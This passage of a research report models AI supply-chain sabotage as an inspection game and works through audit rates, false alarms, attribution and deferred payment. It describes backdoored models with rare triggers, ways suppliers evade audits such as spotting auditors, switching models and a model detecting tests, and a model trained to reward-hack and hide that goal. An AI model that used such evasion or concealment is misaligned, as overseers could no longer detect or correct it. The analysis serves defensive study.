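So far no audit has accused an honest supplier. Suppose now that an audit of an honest model raises a false alarm with probability α, which costs the supplier F in lost sales, legal fees or reputation. Honesty no longer earns 0 but −aαF, while sabotage still earns g − ad(g + L). The supplier stays honest if

ad(g + L) ≥ g + aαF.

The buyer must therefore audit at a rate of at least g/(d(g + L) − αF). With α = 0.1 and F = 40, the minimum audit rate rises from 40% to about 48%. The lowest detection rate at which auditing can deter sabotage also rises, from 0.2 to 0.28.

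If a false accusation hurts as much as a correct one (F = L), the condition becomes

adg + a(d − α)L ≥ g.

The penalty L now matters only in proportion to d − α, the difference between the rates at which the audit accuses guilty and honest suppliers. If the audit accuses both equally often, the penalty gives suppliers no reason to be honest, however severe it is. Such an audit can deter sabotage only by blocking every sabotaged model, which would mean blocking every honest one too.

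False alarms may also drive honest suppliers away. At an audit rate of 48%, an honest supplier loses an average of about 1.9 per delivery to false accusations. A supplier whose normal profit per delivery is smaller than that will sell to someone else, and the suppliers who remain may be those with reasons other than profit to stay.

An auditor who accuses on slight evidence usually catches more sabotage but also falsely accuses more honest suppliers. Avenhaus analyses this trade-off for treaties. When the inspector can only choose between verifying at a fixed false-alarm probability and not verifying, certain compliance is not an equilibrium, because an inspector facing a compliant state would rather not verify than risk a false alarm. He then changes the rules so that the inspector always verifies, but chooses the false-alarm probability and credibly announces it. The inspector's best choice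 is the lowest probability at which the state has no reason to cheat, and the state complies.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a test's detection rate is the square root of its false-alarm rate, α. An auditor who accepts 1% false alarms then finds 10% of sabotage, and one who accepts 25% finds half. If the buyer audits every model, and F and L are both 40, the supplier is honest when 50√α ≥ 10 + 40α, which first holds at α = 0.0625. The auditor should therefore accept false alarms on about 6% of honest models to find 25% of sabotage. Every supplier would sabotage under a stricter standard of proof with only 1% false alarms, even though that standard sounds fairer. A looser standard would still deter sabotage, but it would accuse more honest suppliers for no benefit.

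In most audit models, the detection rate is simply an assumption. Lin and colleagues derive theirs from a statistical test. Their standard for proper deletion compares a model from which the company removed the data after training with a model that never contained the data. The probability of any outcome under one may exceed its probability under the other by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A small ε means thorough deletion. The auditor has to decide which kind of model it is looking at, and can make two errors: a false alarm, with probability α, and a missed violation, with probability β. The standard implies that α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore

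β ≥ (1 − δ − α)e^−ε.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a negligible δ, any single test detects at most 14% of violations at ε = 0.1, 65% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. Careless deletion, which leaves a larger ε, is therefore much easier to detect than nearly complete deletion.

Lin and colleagues let the auditor run several independent tests and penalise the company if it fails any of them. Ten tests at ε = 0.1 would raise detection from 14% to about 78%, but by the same arithmetic the auditor would also accuse 40% of companies that had deleted everything. The main analysis leaves out false alarms, although Lin and colleagues report in an appendix that their main conclusions hold when false alarms are included. They also warn that tests of the same model may make related errors, which would make repetition less useful. Their limit follows from a mathematical definition of deletion, but sabotage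 has no comparable definition, so researchers have to measure d by experiment.

### When the buyer cannot tell who did it

An audit may find a hidden behaviour without showing which supplier planted it. Let t be the attribution probability, the chance that the buyer pins detected sabotage on the supplier responsible. Detection still costs that supplier its gain g, because the buyer rejects the model, but the supplier now loses L only with probability t. Sabotage earns (1 − ad)g − adtL on average, so the supplier stays honest if

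ad(g + tL) ≥ g.

The deterrence threshold rises from g/(g + L) to g/(g + tL).

| Attribution probability t | Deterrence threshold | Audit rate needed if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | No rate is enough |

If four companies have handled a model and the buyer can do no better than guess, t is 0.25 and the buyer has to audit every model. If the supplier collects its gain before the audit, the threshold rises to g/(tL), which reaches 1 at t = 0.25, so only detection that is certain would deter the supplier.

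A buyer could instead hold its direct supplier responsible for any sabotage in the model, whoever committed it. That supplier would then have a good reason to audit the companies further up the chain. But it would also be penalized for sabotage it did not commit, which discourages honest suppliers as false alarms do. A base developer with no contract with the buyer might also still escape punishment.

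Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky studied a richer version of the problem, motivated by cyberattacks, in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020). Their defender faces several possible attackers, sees only an unreliable signal of who is responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more of the suspicion, so the others have less to fear and also attack more. By the same logic, a supplier with a bad reputation could draw suspicion away from its competitors. They also found that better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute, whereas reducing false alarms always helps. The supplier formula cannot produce the first of these effects, because it treats t as fixed and considers one supplier at a time. A later section covers real disputes over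 blame.

### Few audits and many updates

Suppliers update their models often, and a buyer may be able to afford only a few audits a year. Von Stengel's game, an extension of Dresher's test-ban game, describes this situation. The inspector has m inspections for n periods, and the violator can count them as they happen. An inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it and ends the game. The violator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation and −b for a detected one, and in the simplest version the inspector's payoff is the negative of the violator's.

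With one inspection and one planned violation, von Stengel's general formulas imply that the inspector checks the first period with probability 1/(n + b) and has an expected payoff of −(n − 1)/(n + b). For four updates (n = 4) and a penalty factor of 1 (b = 1), the probability is 1/5 and the payoff is −3/5.

| Update | Chance of inspection if the inspector has not yet used it | Overall chance of inspection |
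|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 |

Several different plans give the supplier an expected gain of 3/5. If it sabotages the first update, it succeeds with probability 4/5 and gets caught with probability 1/5, so its expected gain is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. If it waits until the last update, there is a 3/5 chance that the inspector has already used the inspection and the supplier can sabotage safely. Otherwise, the last update is certain to be inspected and the supplier stays honest. The last update has a higher chance of inspection than the first because a supplier that has waited until then knows whether the inspection has been used.

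Seeing the inspections helps the supplier. If it could not tell whether the inspector had used the inspection, the inspector would do best to inspect one of the four updates, chosen with equal probability, and the supplier's expected gain would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The supplier gains more when one inspection has to cover more updates. With weekly updates and one inspection a year, its expected gain would be about 0.96.

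A heavier penalty reduces the supplier's gain here even without commitment, because an inspector with a fixed number of inspections saves nothing by leaving one unused. If the penalty is four times the gain, as in the running example, the supplier's expected gain from four updates falls from 3/5 to 3/8. The expected gain stays above zero as long as there are fewer inspections than updates, because the inspector may run out of inspections before the last update.

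When the inspector commits to the plan in von Stengel's version with separate payoffs for each side, the supplier stays honest while any inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out. If the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a successful one, commitment reduces its expected loss in the four-update game from 0.86 to 0.6.

The inspector can do much better if it never runs out of inspections. Suppose it commits to auditing each update with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If inspections always succeed and the penalty is four times the gain, this probability is exactly the deterrence threshold, so no update is worth sabotaging. The inspector averages 0.8 audits over the four updates, fewer than the single guaranteed inspection that left the supplier an expected gain of 3/8. It must be able to pay for more audits in some years, but all four updates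 would need one only once in 625 years on average. Von Stengel mentions a similar scheme as a possible extension, with a public random device and an agreed overall frequency instead of a fixed number of inspections.

Von Stengel also shows that the best inspection plan does not depend on how many violations the supplier intends or has already got away with, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the supplier would have gained from it. The inspector then does not need to know whether earlier updates were clean.

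Repeated audits are more effective against a hidden behaviour that stays in the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and finds a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three. This calculation assumes that the audits are independent. An auditor whose method cannot detect a certain kind of trigger will miss it every year.

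The game also ends when the inspector catches a violation, whereas a real supplier might remove the behaviour the auditor found and plant a different one. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this possibility. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm caught and punished can pay to redesign the violation, which the regulator then has to detect again. When the law limits the penalty, there are three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator recognises the violation, or it keeps redesigning.

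Better monitoring stops the firm from repeatedly redesigning its misconduct only if the regulator invests enough. A smaller investment produces more cases without reducing the total harm, because the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same misconduct. If the firm can also use AI to redesign more cheaply, the regulator has to invest even more. Jin and colleagues find that when people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

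A supplier that has planted one trigger in an AI model may find redesign quite easy, since it already knows how to plant another. A buyer that accepts a corrected model and carries on as before should therefore expect a second attempt. The buyer's punishment need not be permanent. Lukyanov finds that a public punishment of limited length can discipline the sender as effectively as ending the relationship, but in his model the sender cannot make its next deception harder to detect.

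### Many hiding places

Even in a thorough audit of a single model, the auditor has to choose where to look. Chip buyers have the same problem, and game-theoretic work on it is the closest published research to the case of an untrusted AI supplier. Many companies send their chip designs to outside manufacturers, which could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that stays inactive until certain conditions occur. Testing for every possible Trojan would cost too much, so the buyer has to decide which types to test for, while the manufacturer decides which type, if any, to insert.

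Brahma, Njilla and Nan, in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*, first consider a buyer that can test a chip for only one type of hardware Trojan. An undetected Trojan of type i does damage Vi, the manufacturer pays a fine F if a test finds it, and a clean chip is worth B to the buyer. In their example, the first type does damage of 20 and costs 10 to test for, the second does damage of 40 and costs 20 to test for, and the fine is 100. In equilibrium, the buyer tests for the first type 46% of the time and the second 54% of the time, while the manufacturer inserts each type half the time. The manufacturer never supplies a clean chip because, according to Brahma and colleagues, doing so is strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy is better for the manufacturer whatever the buyer does.

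Their own figures show that this is not always true. A manufacturer that inserts either Trojan loses 20 on average against the buyer's equilibrium tests. The game is zero-sum, so an honest manufacturer loses B, the buyer's benefit, but gains the buyer's spending on tests, which averages about 15.4. Honesty therefore earns 15.4 − B, which is better than −20 whenever B is below about 35. In that case the manufacturer would rather supply clean chips, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

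Honesty looks so unattractive because the zero-sum assumption makes the manufacturer lose whenever the customer receives a working chip and gain whenever the customer wastes money on tests. These payoffs might well fit a hostile state that wants to weaken a rival's army, but they don't fit a commercial supplier, because a satisfied customer pays and comes back. For a commercial supplier, honest business is worth at least 0, as in the basic game.

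Brahma and colleagues also consider a buyer with a budget C that can test for several types. The manufacturer inserts nothing if

C > Σ ci(B + Vi)/(F + Vi),

where ci is the cost of testing for type i and the sum runs over all types. With B = 80, damage of 20 and 40, a fine of 150 and a cost of 30 per test, the critical budget is 17.6 + 18.9 = 36.6. Testing every chip for both types would cost 60. At a budget of 35, only slightly too low, the manufacturer always inserts a Trojan. Yet the buyer's expected payoff falls only from 80 to about 75, because in this model it collects a fine of 150 whenever it catches one. A real buyer could hardly count on such a payment, and would find the shortfall much more painful.

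For a commercial supplier that earns 0 from honesty, B drops out of the condition. Each term becomes ciVi/(F + Vi), which is the cost of a test multiplied by the ordinary deterrence threshold g/(g + L) for that hiding place. The critical budget falls from 36.6 to 9.8, so a buyer that mistakes a commercial supplier for a hostile state would spend almost four times what it needs to.

The buyer has to reach the threshold for every possible hiding place, because the supplier will use whichever one the buyer has neglected. If each test covers one place, the cost of deterrence grows in proportion to the number of places. A chip may have a manageable list of known Trojan types, but almost any word, date or combination of circumstances could trigger a hidden behaviour in a language model. Tests that try one trigger at a time can't reach the threshold at any reasonable cost, so deterrence depends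 on methods that can rule out many triggers at once.

Brahma, Nan and Njilla, in *Strategic Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types*, sort Trojans into classes and find that a manufacturer favours classes with more types. If two classes do equal damage but one contains ten times as many types, the manufacturer chooses it ten times as often. They also let the buyer test repeatedly, and conclude that the manufacturer is certain to insert nothing only when the possible tests outnumber all the types. That requirement is probably far too strict, because their formula for the buyer's payoff includes the fine even when the manufacturer has inserted nothing. One of their examples has six types in two classes, with damage of 3 and 2 and a fine of 25. If an honest manufacturer pays no fine, one test chosen at random from the six is enough to deter insertion, because it finds any given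 Trojan with probability 1/6, and the highest detection probability needed for deterrence is 3/28.

All these results assume that both sides judge probabilities correctly. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Under the paper's formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5), a person treats a 1% chance as about 12% and a 90% chance as about 72%.

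Their example has four Trojans, with damage of 1, 2, 4 and 12, a fine of 8 and a buyer that can test for two types at a time. When both sides distort probabilities in this way, the buyer concentrates on the two most damaging Trojans, testing for them together 55% of the time. The manufacturer shifts towards the two least damaging ones, which the buyer now tends to neglect. The buyer's expected payoff falls from 2.19 to 1.54, and the fine at which the two sides break even rises from about 3 to about 4. If the buyer's judgement is much more distorted than the manufacturer's, the buyer's payoff falls by about 76%. If the manufacturer's is much more distorted, it keeps inserting the most damaging Trojan and the buyer catches it every time.

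These simulations use invented damage figures and assume the manufacturer always inserts something, so they can't show how often a supplier would choose honesty. They do suggest a likely mistake for AI auditors, which is to spend nearly all their effort on catastrophic behaviours and leave a supplier free to plant something smaller, such as a bias towards its own products.

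## Theory: how downloaded weights and hosted APIs change the game

A supplier cannot alter weights that a user has already downloaded, but with a hosted API it keeps the only copy of the model and can replace it at any time. This difference affects the chance that sabotage is exposed and how much the supplier loses if it is. No published model appears to compare the two, so the comparison below combines parts of standard models. Its figures are invented, except where they come from a named paper.

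Taylor and Wiggins (1997), in *Competition or Compensation*, compare two similar arrangements in manufacturing for getting good parts from a supplier. In what they call the American system, suppliers compete for each contract, and the buyer places large orders and inspects them. In the Japanese system, the buyer makes small, repeated purchases without inspecting them and pays the supplier a premium. The better choice depends on the ratio of set-up costs to inspection costs.

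Downloading weights is like buying a large order that can be inspected on arrival, while using an API is like making a series of small purchases from a supplier that wants to keep the business. The prospect of losing future sales deters that supplier from sabotage only if the buyer has some chance of finding it. An API buyer may never notice a hidden behaviour, unlike a factory buying parts, which soon notices if they don't fit.

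### Downloaded weights

A buyer can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint of the file, and check that its copy is identical to the one an auditor examined. The supplier cannot give auditors a clean model and customers a sabotaged one without leaving two different files in circulation. Anyone can also keep inspecting the file for years, using tools developed after its release.

If k inspectors each audit the model with probability a, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds sabotage is

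1 − (1 − ad)^k.

Suppose ten organisations each independently have a 10% chance of auditing a model, and an audit finds sabotage half the time. Each organisation has only a 5% chance of finding it, but together they have a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, chance. They carry out one audit between them on average, but agreeing that exactly one of them would audit would raise the chance to 50%. Without coordination, sometimes several audit the same model and sometimes none do.

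A supplier that gives its model away has no sales to lose. If its gain from sabotage is 10 and its loss from exposure is 5, the deterrence threshold is 10/15, or 0.67. The chance that any of the ten inspectors detects the sabotage is well below that, so sabotage earns the supplier about 4 on average.

Exposure may also come too late. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026), a proposal for catching contradictory claims in supply-chain records, models the chance of detection by time t as 1 − e^(−hλt), where h is the number of observers and λ is the rate at which each makes discoveries. With ten observers who would each take 20 years on average to make a discovery, the chance of detection is 39% after one year and 78% after three. By then the weights may be in many other products, and nobody can recall the copies. If the supplier keeps a share v of its gain after exposure, the threshold rises to g/((1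 − v)g + L). With a gain of 10, half of it kept, and a loss of 5, the threshold is 1, so only certain detection would deter the supplier.

Assuming independence also overstates the chance of detection, because auditors tend to use the same published tools, which miss the same things. Suppose d is 0.5 because the shared tool always finds half of all kinds of hidden behaviour and never finds the other half. The chance of detection is then d(1 − (1 − a)^k), which is 0.33 for ten inspectors instead of 0.40. It never exceeds 0.5 however many inspectors there are, so they cannot deter a supplier with only 5 to lose. A supplier can also run a public tool on its own sabotaged model before release and choose a behaviour that the tool misses. Inspectors who develop different methods, and keep some of them private, therefore add more to deterrence than the same number of inspectors with one method.

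### Free-riding among buyers

An audit of public weights benefits everyone who uses them, so each buyer would rather someone else paid for it. Suppose ten buyers use the same model, with the basic game's figures (g = 10, L = 40, d = 0.5, c = 1, H = 100). Any buyer that finds sabotage warns the others before they use the model.

In equilibrium, the combined chance of exposure must leave the supplier indifferent, so it is 0.2 however many buyers there are. Each of the ten buyers audits only 4.4% of models, compared with 40% for a single buyer. An audit is also worth less to the buyer that pays for it, because someone else might have found the sabotage anyway. Sabotage has to be more common before buyers will audit at all:

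s = c/(dH) × ((g + L)/L)^((k − 1)/k).

With ten buyers, the sabotage rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. The formula for many buyers includes L, unlike the formula for a single buyer, so a heavier penalty reduces sabotage when many buyers share inspection.

The buyers could do far better together. A consortium that bore the harm to all ten buyers would find audits worthwhile at a sabotage rate of only 0.2%. The average cost per buyer, counting both audits and sabotage, would fall from 2 to 0.2.

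Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, found the same pattern in optimistic rollups, blockchain services that accept a claimed result unless someone challenges it. One honest checker is enough to stop a false claim. In equilibrium, the chance that at least one person checks does not depend on the number of checkers, but false claims become more common as that number grows. For their example with $1 billion to steal and a $1 million deposit at risk, their formulas give about 0.9 false claims per million with one checker and 3.4 with twelve. They recommend using as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case a few go offline.

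Clothing companies face a similar problem with unsafe factories. *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) models two buyers with a common supplier. The buyers can audit separately, with or without sharing the results, or pay for one joint audit. If they share results or audit jointly, both drop a supplier that fails. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas and the values in one of its plots, with the audit-cost parameter set at 100.

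| Arrangement | Audit level | Supplier's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate audits | 31% | 39% |
| Shared results | 21% | 47% |
| Joint audit | 44% | 56% |

Each buyer audits less when it can see the other's results, but compliance still rises here because the supplier risks losing both customers at once. If audits are very cheap (a cost parameter below about 18 in this example), each buyer relies so heavily on the other that compliance is lower than with separate audits. A joint audit always produces the highest compliance in the model because the buyers split the cost and check more thoroughly.

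Competition between buyers complicates this. *Cooperative Approaches to Managing Social Responsibility in a Market with Externalities* finds that joint audits and shared audit results don't necessarily improve suppliers' conduct, especially when one firm benefits from violations at another firm's supplier. A bank that finds sabotage in a model its rivals also use might stop using the model without warning them, since it could benefit from the harm to them.

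Even a consortium has to make sure its auditors do the work. *opML* (2024), which describes a system for checking AI computations on a blockchain, proposes an "attention challenge" for this purpose. The supplier of a result first publishes only a hash of it. Each checker combines the result with its own address, and must respond if the hash of that combination falls below a set number. A checker that has not done the calculation cannot tell whether it has to respond, and pays a penalty if it fails to respond when required.

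This works for a calculation with one right answer, but an audit for hidden behaviour doesn't have one, so test cases are a better option for AI audits. Mamageishvili and Felten point out that if the system's designer deliberately submitted enough false claims, checkers would always check. A consortium could likewise slip models with known sabotage among those it sends to auditors. If it paid a bonus of 200 for each find, test cases in slightly more than 1% of models would make audits worthwhile even if no real supplier ever cheated.

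### Hosted APIs and the probability of evasion

An API supplier can escape an audit even if the auditor's method would have found the sabotage. It can recognise the auditor's account or style of questions and answer with a clean model. It can sabotage the answers to one customer only, so that audits by other customers find nothing. Or it can pass the audit and change the model the next day. If e is the probability that the supplier escapes a given audit in one of these ways, the detection rate falls from d to d(1 − e). If each of the three ways works 20% of the time, independently of the others, e is about 0.49.

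*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports widespread model substitution among the unofficial API resellers in its audit. A dishonest supplier may also switch models for only a random share of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to lower e with test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the supplier cannot pick them out. Such prompts do not help when the supplier targets a customer other than the one running the tests.

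An API supplier, however, usually has more to lose. Suppose it earns 2 a month from a buyer, and there is a 2% chance each month that this business will end for reasons other than exposure. Its expected future profit is 2/0.02, or 100. If the buyer audits every version it uses (a = 1), d is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the chance of exposure is 0.15. With a loss of 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09. The chance of exposure is above that, so sabotage would cost the supplier 6.5 on average.

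This assumes that the buyer would stop paying after a bad audit. DoorDash estimated that replacing an embedded model could take six months, which suggests that some buyers would stay for a while. If the supplier had a 10% chance each month of losing the business even without a bad audit, its expected future profit would be only 20, and the threshold would rise to 0.33.

Auditing may also change the probability of evasion. Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, study factories that can either take more care to prevent harm or put more effort into hiding problems from the auditor. More frequent audits can lead a supplier to hide more and take less care. This is bound to happen if the supplier is already likely to hide problems successfully, and penalties for deceiving the auditor may make it worse. In the API example, a buyer that audits 70% of versions has a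 0.105 chance of exposing sabotage, which is enough to deter it. If the buyer audits 100% and the supplier responds by raising e from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance falls to 0.075, which is too low to deter sabotage. A buyer whose supplier is good at evasion should therefore spend money on disguising its audits before paying for more of them.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the published game closest to the API case. A host replaces the agreed model with one that earns it more, and tries to collect the largest total reward before a monitor stops the deployment. The monitor watches the outputs, tries to detect the change as soon as possible, and stops the deployment when it is confident enough that the model has changed.

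The monitor limits its false-alarm probability to α. It adds up the evidence from each response, which on average equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For small α, the monitor needs about log(1/α)/KL responses on average. The host therefore chooses the model that gives the most reward per unit of evidence. A common fine-tuning method that rewards performance and penalises KL divergence from the original would produce the same model.

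A rarer trigger therefore delays detection of a hidden behaviour without giving the supplier more successes before detection. Suppose the behaviour appears in one response in 100,000 and gives one unit of evidence each time. With α at 5%, the monitor needs about three units, so detection takes roughly 300,000 responses, and the behaviour succeeds about three times in that period. If the trigger is ten times rarer, detection takes ten times as long, but the supplier still gets about three successes.

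The game makes the monitor's task easier than it is in practice, because the monitor sees the same outputs as everyone else, so e is zero, and knows which altered model to test for. But the game also favours the host, which loses only further reward when caught and so always cheats. Adding a loss L when the host is caught would deter it if L exceeded its total expected reward before detection.

Some misconduct leaves no evidence. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) considers providers that charge for the number of reasoning paths a model tries before it settles on an answer. A dishonest provider can generate unnecessary paths and reorder them so that each one looks necessary. The resulting record is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, so d is effectively zero and no audit of the record can deter the overcharging. A fixed price per answer would remove the incentive, because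 extra paths would earn the provider nothing.

### When the ranking reverses

In the two main examples, the API supplier is honest and the supplier of downloaded weights is not, even though the chance of exposure is much higher for the weights. Small changes to the figures reverse this result. In the table below, the gain from sabotage is always 10, and any value not listed is the same as in the main examples.

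| Distribution | Chance of exposure | Threshold | Supplier's average profit from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 10 inspectors, L = 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Weights, 22 inspectors, L = 5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.1 |
| Weights, 10 inspectors, L = 20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −2.0 |
| API, e = 0.5, L = 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −6.5 |
| API, e = 0.8, L = 100 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| API, e = 0.5, L = 40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

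The API's advantage here comes entirely from the supplier's larger potential loss. A potential loss of 15 is enough to deter the supplier of the weights, while the API supplier must stand to lose at least 57. A large company that publishes weights under its own name and also sells other services may well have as much to lose as an API supplier. If that company stood to lose 100, two independent inspectors who each have a 5% chance of finding sabotage would be enough to deter it.

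For an API, the result depends heavily on e. Sabotage becomes worthwhile once e exceeds 0.70, but a buyer can't directly tell whether e is 0.5 or 0.8, because a successful evasion looks exactly like a clean audit. Measured detection rates, covered in later sections, also differ between downloaded weights and APIs.

### Deferred payment

A buyer can also raise the supplier's loss by holding back payment until the product has proved sound. Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, compare this with inspection for suppliers that might use cheap or unsafe ingredients. Under deferred payment, the buyer pays only if customers have discovered no adulteration by a certain date. Under inspection, the buyer pays at once if the goods pass a test. Babich and Tang find that deferred payment can deter adulteration completely, but inspection cannot. One of the two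 alone always does as well as both combined.

The result for inspection agrees with the basic game, where a buyer that expects honesty stops paying for audits. Deferred payment avoids this problem because the buyer does not have to keep paying for checks. If the buyer holds back an amount W, the threshold falls to g/(g + L + W). A supplier with a loss of 5 and a 0.40 chance of exposure would stay honest if the buyer held back 10.

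Holding back payment has a cost, since the supplier has to finance its work until it is paid. If the supplier borrows at 10% a year and the buyer at 5%, a year's delay on a payment of 10 costs the two of them a net 0.5, half the price of an audit in the running example. Babich and Tang list this difference in financing rates, relative to how fast customers discover defects, among the factors that decide between deferred payment and inspection. The others are the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy, the buyer's liability, and how much the supplier saves by adulteration. They prefer deferred payment when the threat of adulteration is low. *Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* (2015) finds that holding back only part of the price can also be best, depending on how strongly the supplier is tempted and how information about defects accumulates.

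Deferred payment relies on ordinary use to reveal the problem. Contaminated milk makes people ill, but sabotage that needs a trigger only the supplier knows may never show up by accident. If ordinary use has a 1% chance of revealing the sabotage before payment is due, deterring the supplier requires putting 99 times its gain at risk, the same as for an audit with a 1% chance of detection. Deferred payment is better suited to careless or low-quality work than to well-hidden sabotage, and it doesn't work for weights that the buyer downloads for free.

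### Posted stakes

A supplier that has little to lose could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if someone proves sabotage. An uploader that would otherwise lose only 1 if exposed, and has a 0.40 chance of exposure, would have to deposit about 14 to make a gain of 10 from sabotage unattractive. Cochinescu derives the same condition for supply-chain records. If several parties collude and all of them lose their deposits, each deposit can be proportionally smaller.

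The effect of a forfeited stake on sabotage depends on who receives it. By the paradox of penalties, a fine paid to the state does not change the sabotage rate in the basic game. But if the buyer that finds the sabotage receives the stake S, auditing is worth more to it, and the sabotage rate becomes c/(d(H + S)). With a stake of 100, the rate falls from 2% to 1%. Mamageishvili and Felten note that, in practice, the system pays the checker only part of the deposit and destroys the rest. Otherwise a cheat could recover its full deposit by having a friendly checker expose it. Rewards can also encourage false accusations, so the third party needs a reliable way to settle disputes.

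*opML* describes a way to settle some disputes. Two parties who disagree about the result of a computation compare their results at the halfway point, which shows which half contains the disagreement. They repeat this within that half until only one step is left, and the blockchain carries out that step to see who is right. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. The method can prove that a host ran something other than the named model, but not that the model's developer planted a behaviour, because an honest host would reproduce that behaviour exactly. Cochinescu's scheme has a similar limit, since it penalises only suppliers that contradict themselves, and a supplier that lies consistently keeps its stake.

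### Mixed arrangements

Many buyers run published weights on a third party's machines. The base developer then sees no requests and cannot switch models, so it can evade an audit only through the trigger. The host can see requests and switch models, but the buyer can compare the host's answers with those from its own copy of the weights, which is how the rank-based uniformity test works. The host also has future sales to lose. Deterrence is weakest for the base developer, which may have given the weights away and have very little at stake.

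A buyer could also make the host liable for sabotage in the weights. The host would then pay for the harm to all its customers and, like the consortium, would find audits worthwhile even when sabotage is very rare. Ge and Zhu (2022), in *Accountability and Insurance in IoT Supply Chain*, describe a similar chain for internet-connected devices, in which the buyer penalises its supplier, which can in turn blame its own supplier.

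Ge and Zhu suggest insurance for cases where the buyer cannot hold any supplier responsible. Insurance protects the buyer's finances but gives it less reason to audit. If a policy covers 90% of the harm in the basic game, the harm the buyer bears (H) falls from 100 to 10, and the sabotage rate rises from 2% to 20% unless the insurer requires audits.

A supplier can also install a closed model on the buyer's premises, which the buyer can run but not read. The auditor still sees only inputs and outputs, so d stays at the API level. But the buyer decides when to accept an update and can disconnect the model from the network, which stops the supplier from recognising auditors' accounts or switching models after an audit. The model itself might still detect a test. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the supplier still has 100 to lose, the buyer needs to audit only 34% of versions to deter sabotage,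 compared with 61% for the API.

Another option is to let the buyer check a closed model's computations without seeing the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for fine-tuning and using models in the cloud. The provider commits to hashes of intermediate results as it works. Later, the buyer picks parts of the computation at random, and secure hardware on the provider's side repeats them and reports whether the results match. The provider does not know in advance which parts the buyer will check, so it cannot behave well on those parts alone. Mathematical proofs could give similar assurance without secure hardware, but one such method takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 13 billion parameters.

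Checks are easier if the provider can show the weights to an auditor. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider seals a record of every training step, and the auditor then repeats a random selection of them. An auditor who samples 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of selecting a single falsified step and a 41% chance of selecting at least one of ten. Under the deterrence condition, the provider must therefore stand to lose 19 times its gain to be deterred from falsifying one step, but only about 1.45 times its gain to be deterred from falsifying ten.

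Xia and colleagues also tried to shorten audits by concentrating on steps with unusual records. When the provider had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, this cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. But when the provider had skipped updates, the records looked normal, and an audit able to catch the violation took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. A provider that knows which signs the auditor looks for can choose a violation that doesn't produce them.

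Both systems check whether the provider carried out the agreed training, but neither can establish whether that training was safe. Jin, Zhang and colleagues assume the base model is trustworthy, and Xia and colleagues do not cover harmful training data that the provider openly committed to use. A trigger already present in the base model or the agreed data would therefore pass every check.

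## Detection experiments: auditors who hold the weights

Researchers measure the detection rate d with an experiment called an auditing game. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team, the auditors, tries to find it without knowing what it is. The share of hidden behaviours that the auditors find is an estimate of d. If the auditors are also given some models with no hidden behaviour, the share of those that they wrongly flag is an estimate of the false-alarm rate α.

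An estimate of d applies only to auditors who know as much as the ones in the experiment. Working out which phrase switches off a model's refusals is much easier than working out whether anything is wrong with the model at all. Auditors also do better if they have the original model that the supplier started from, or the supplier's training data. The choice of behaviour matters just as much, since a model that flatters everybody is far easier to notice than a behaviour with a rare trigger. A real saboteur would pick a behaviour auditors usually miss, while researchers tend to pick a varied set, so their averages probably overstate d.

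### Human teams and AI agents

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. The team that failed had only API access and no training data. Because only one team worked under these conditions, it is unclear whether it failed for lack of the weights, for lack of the data or by chance.

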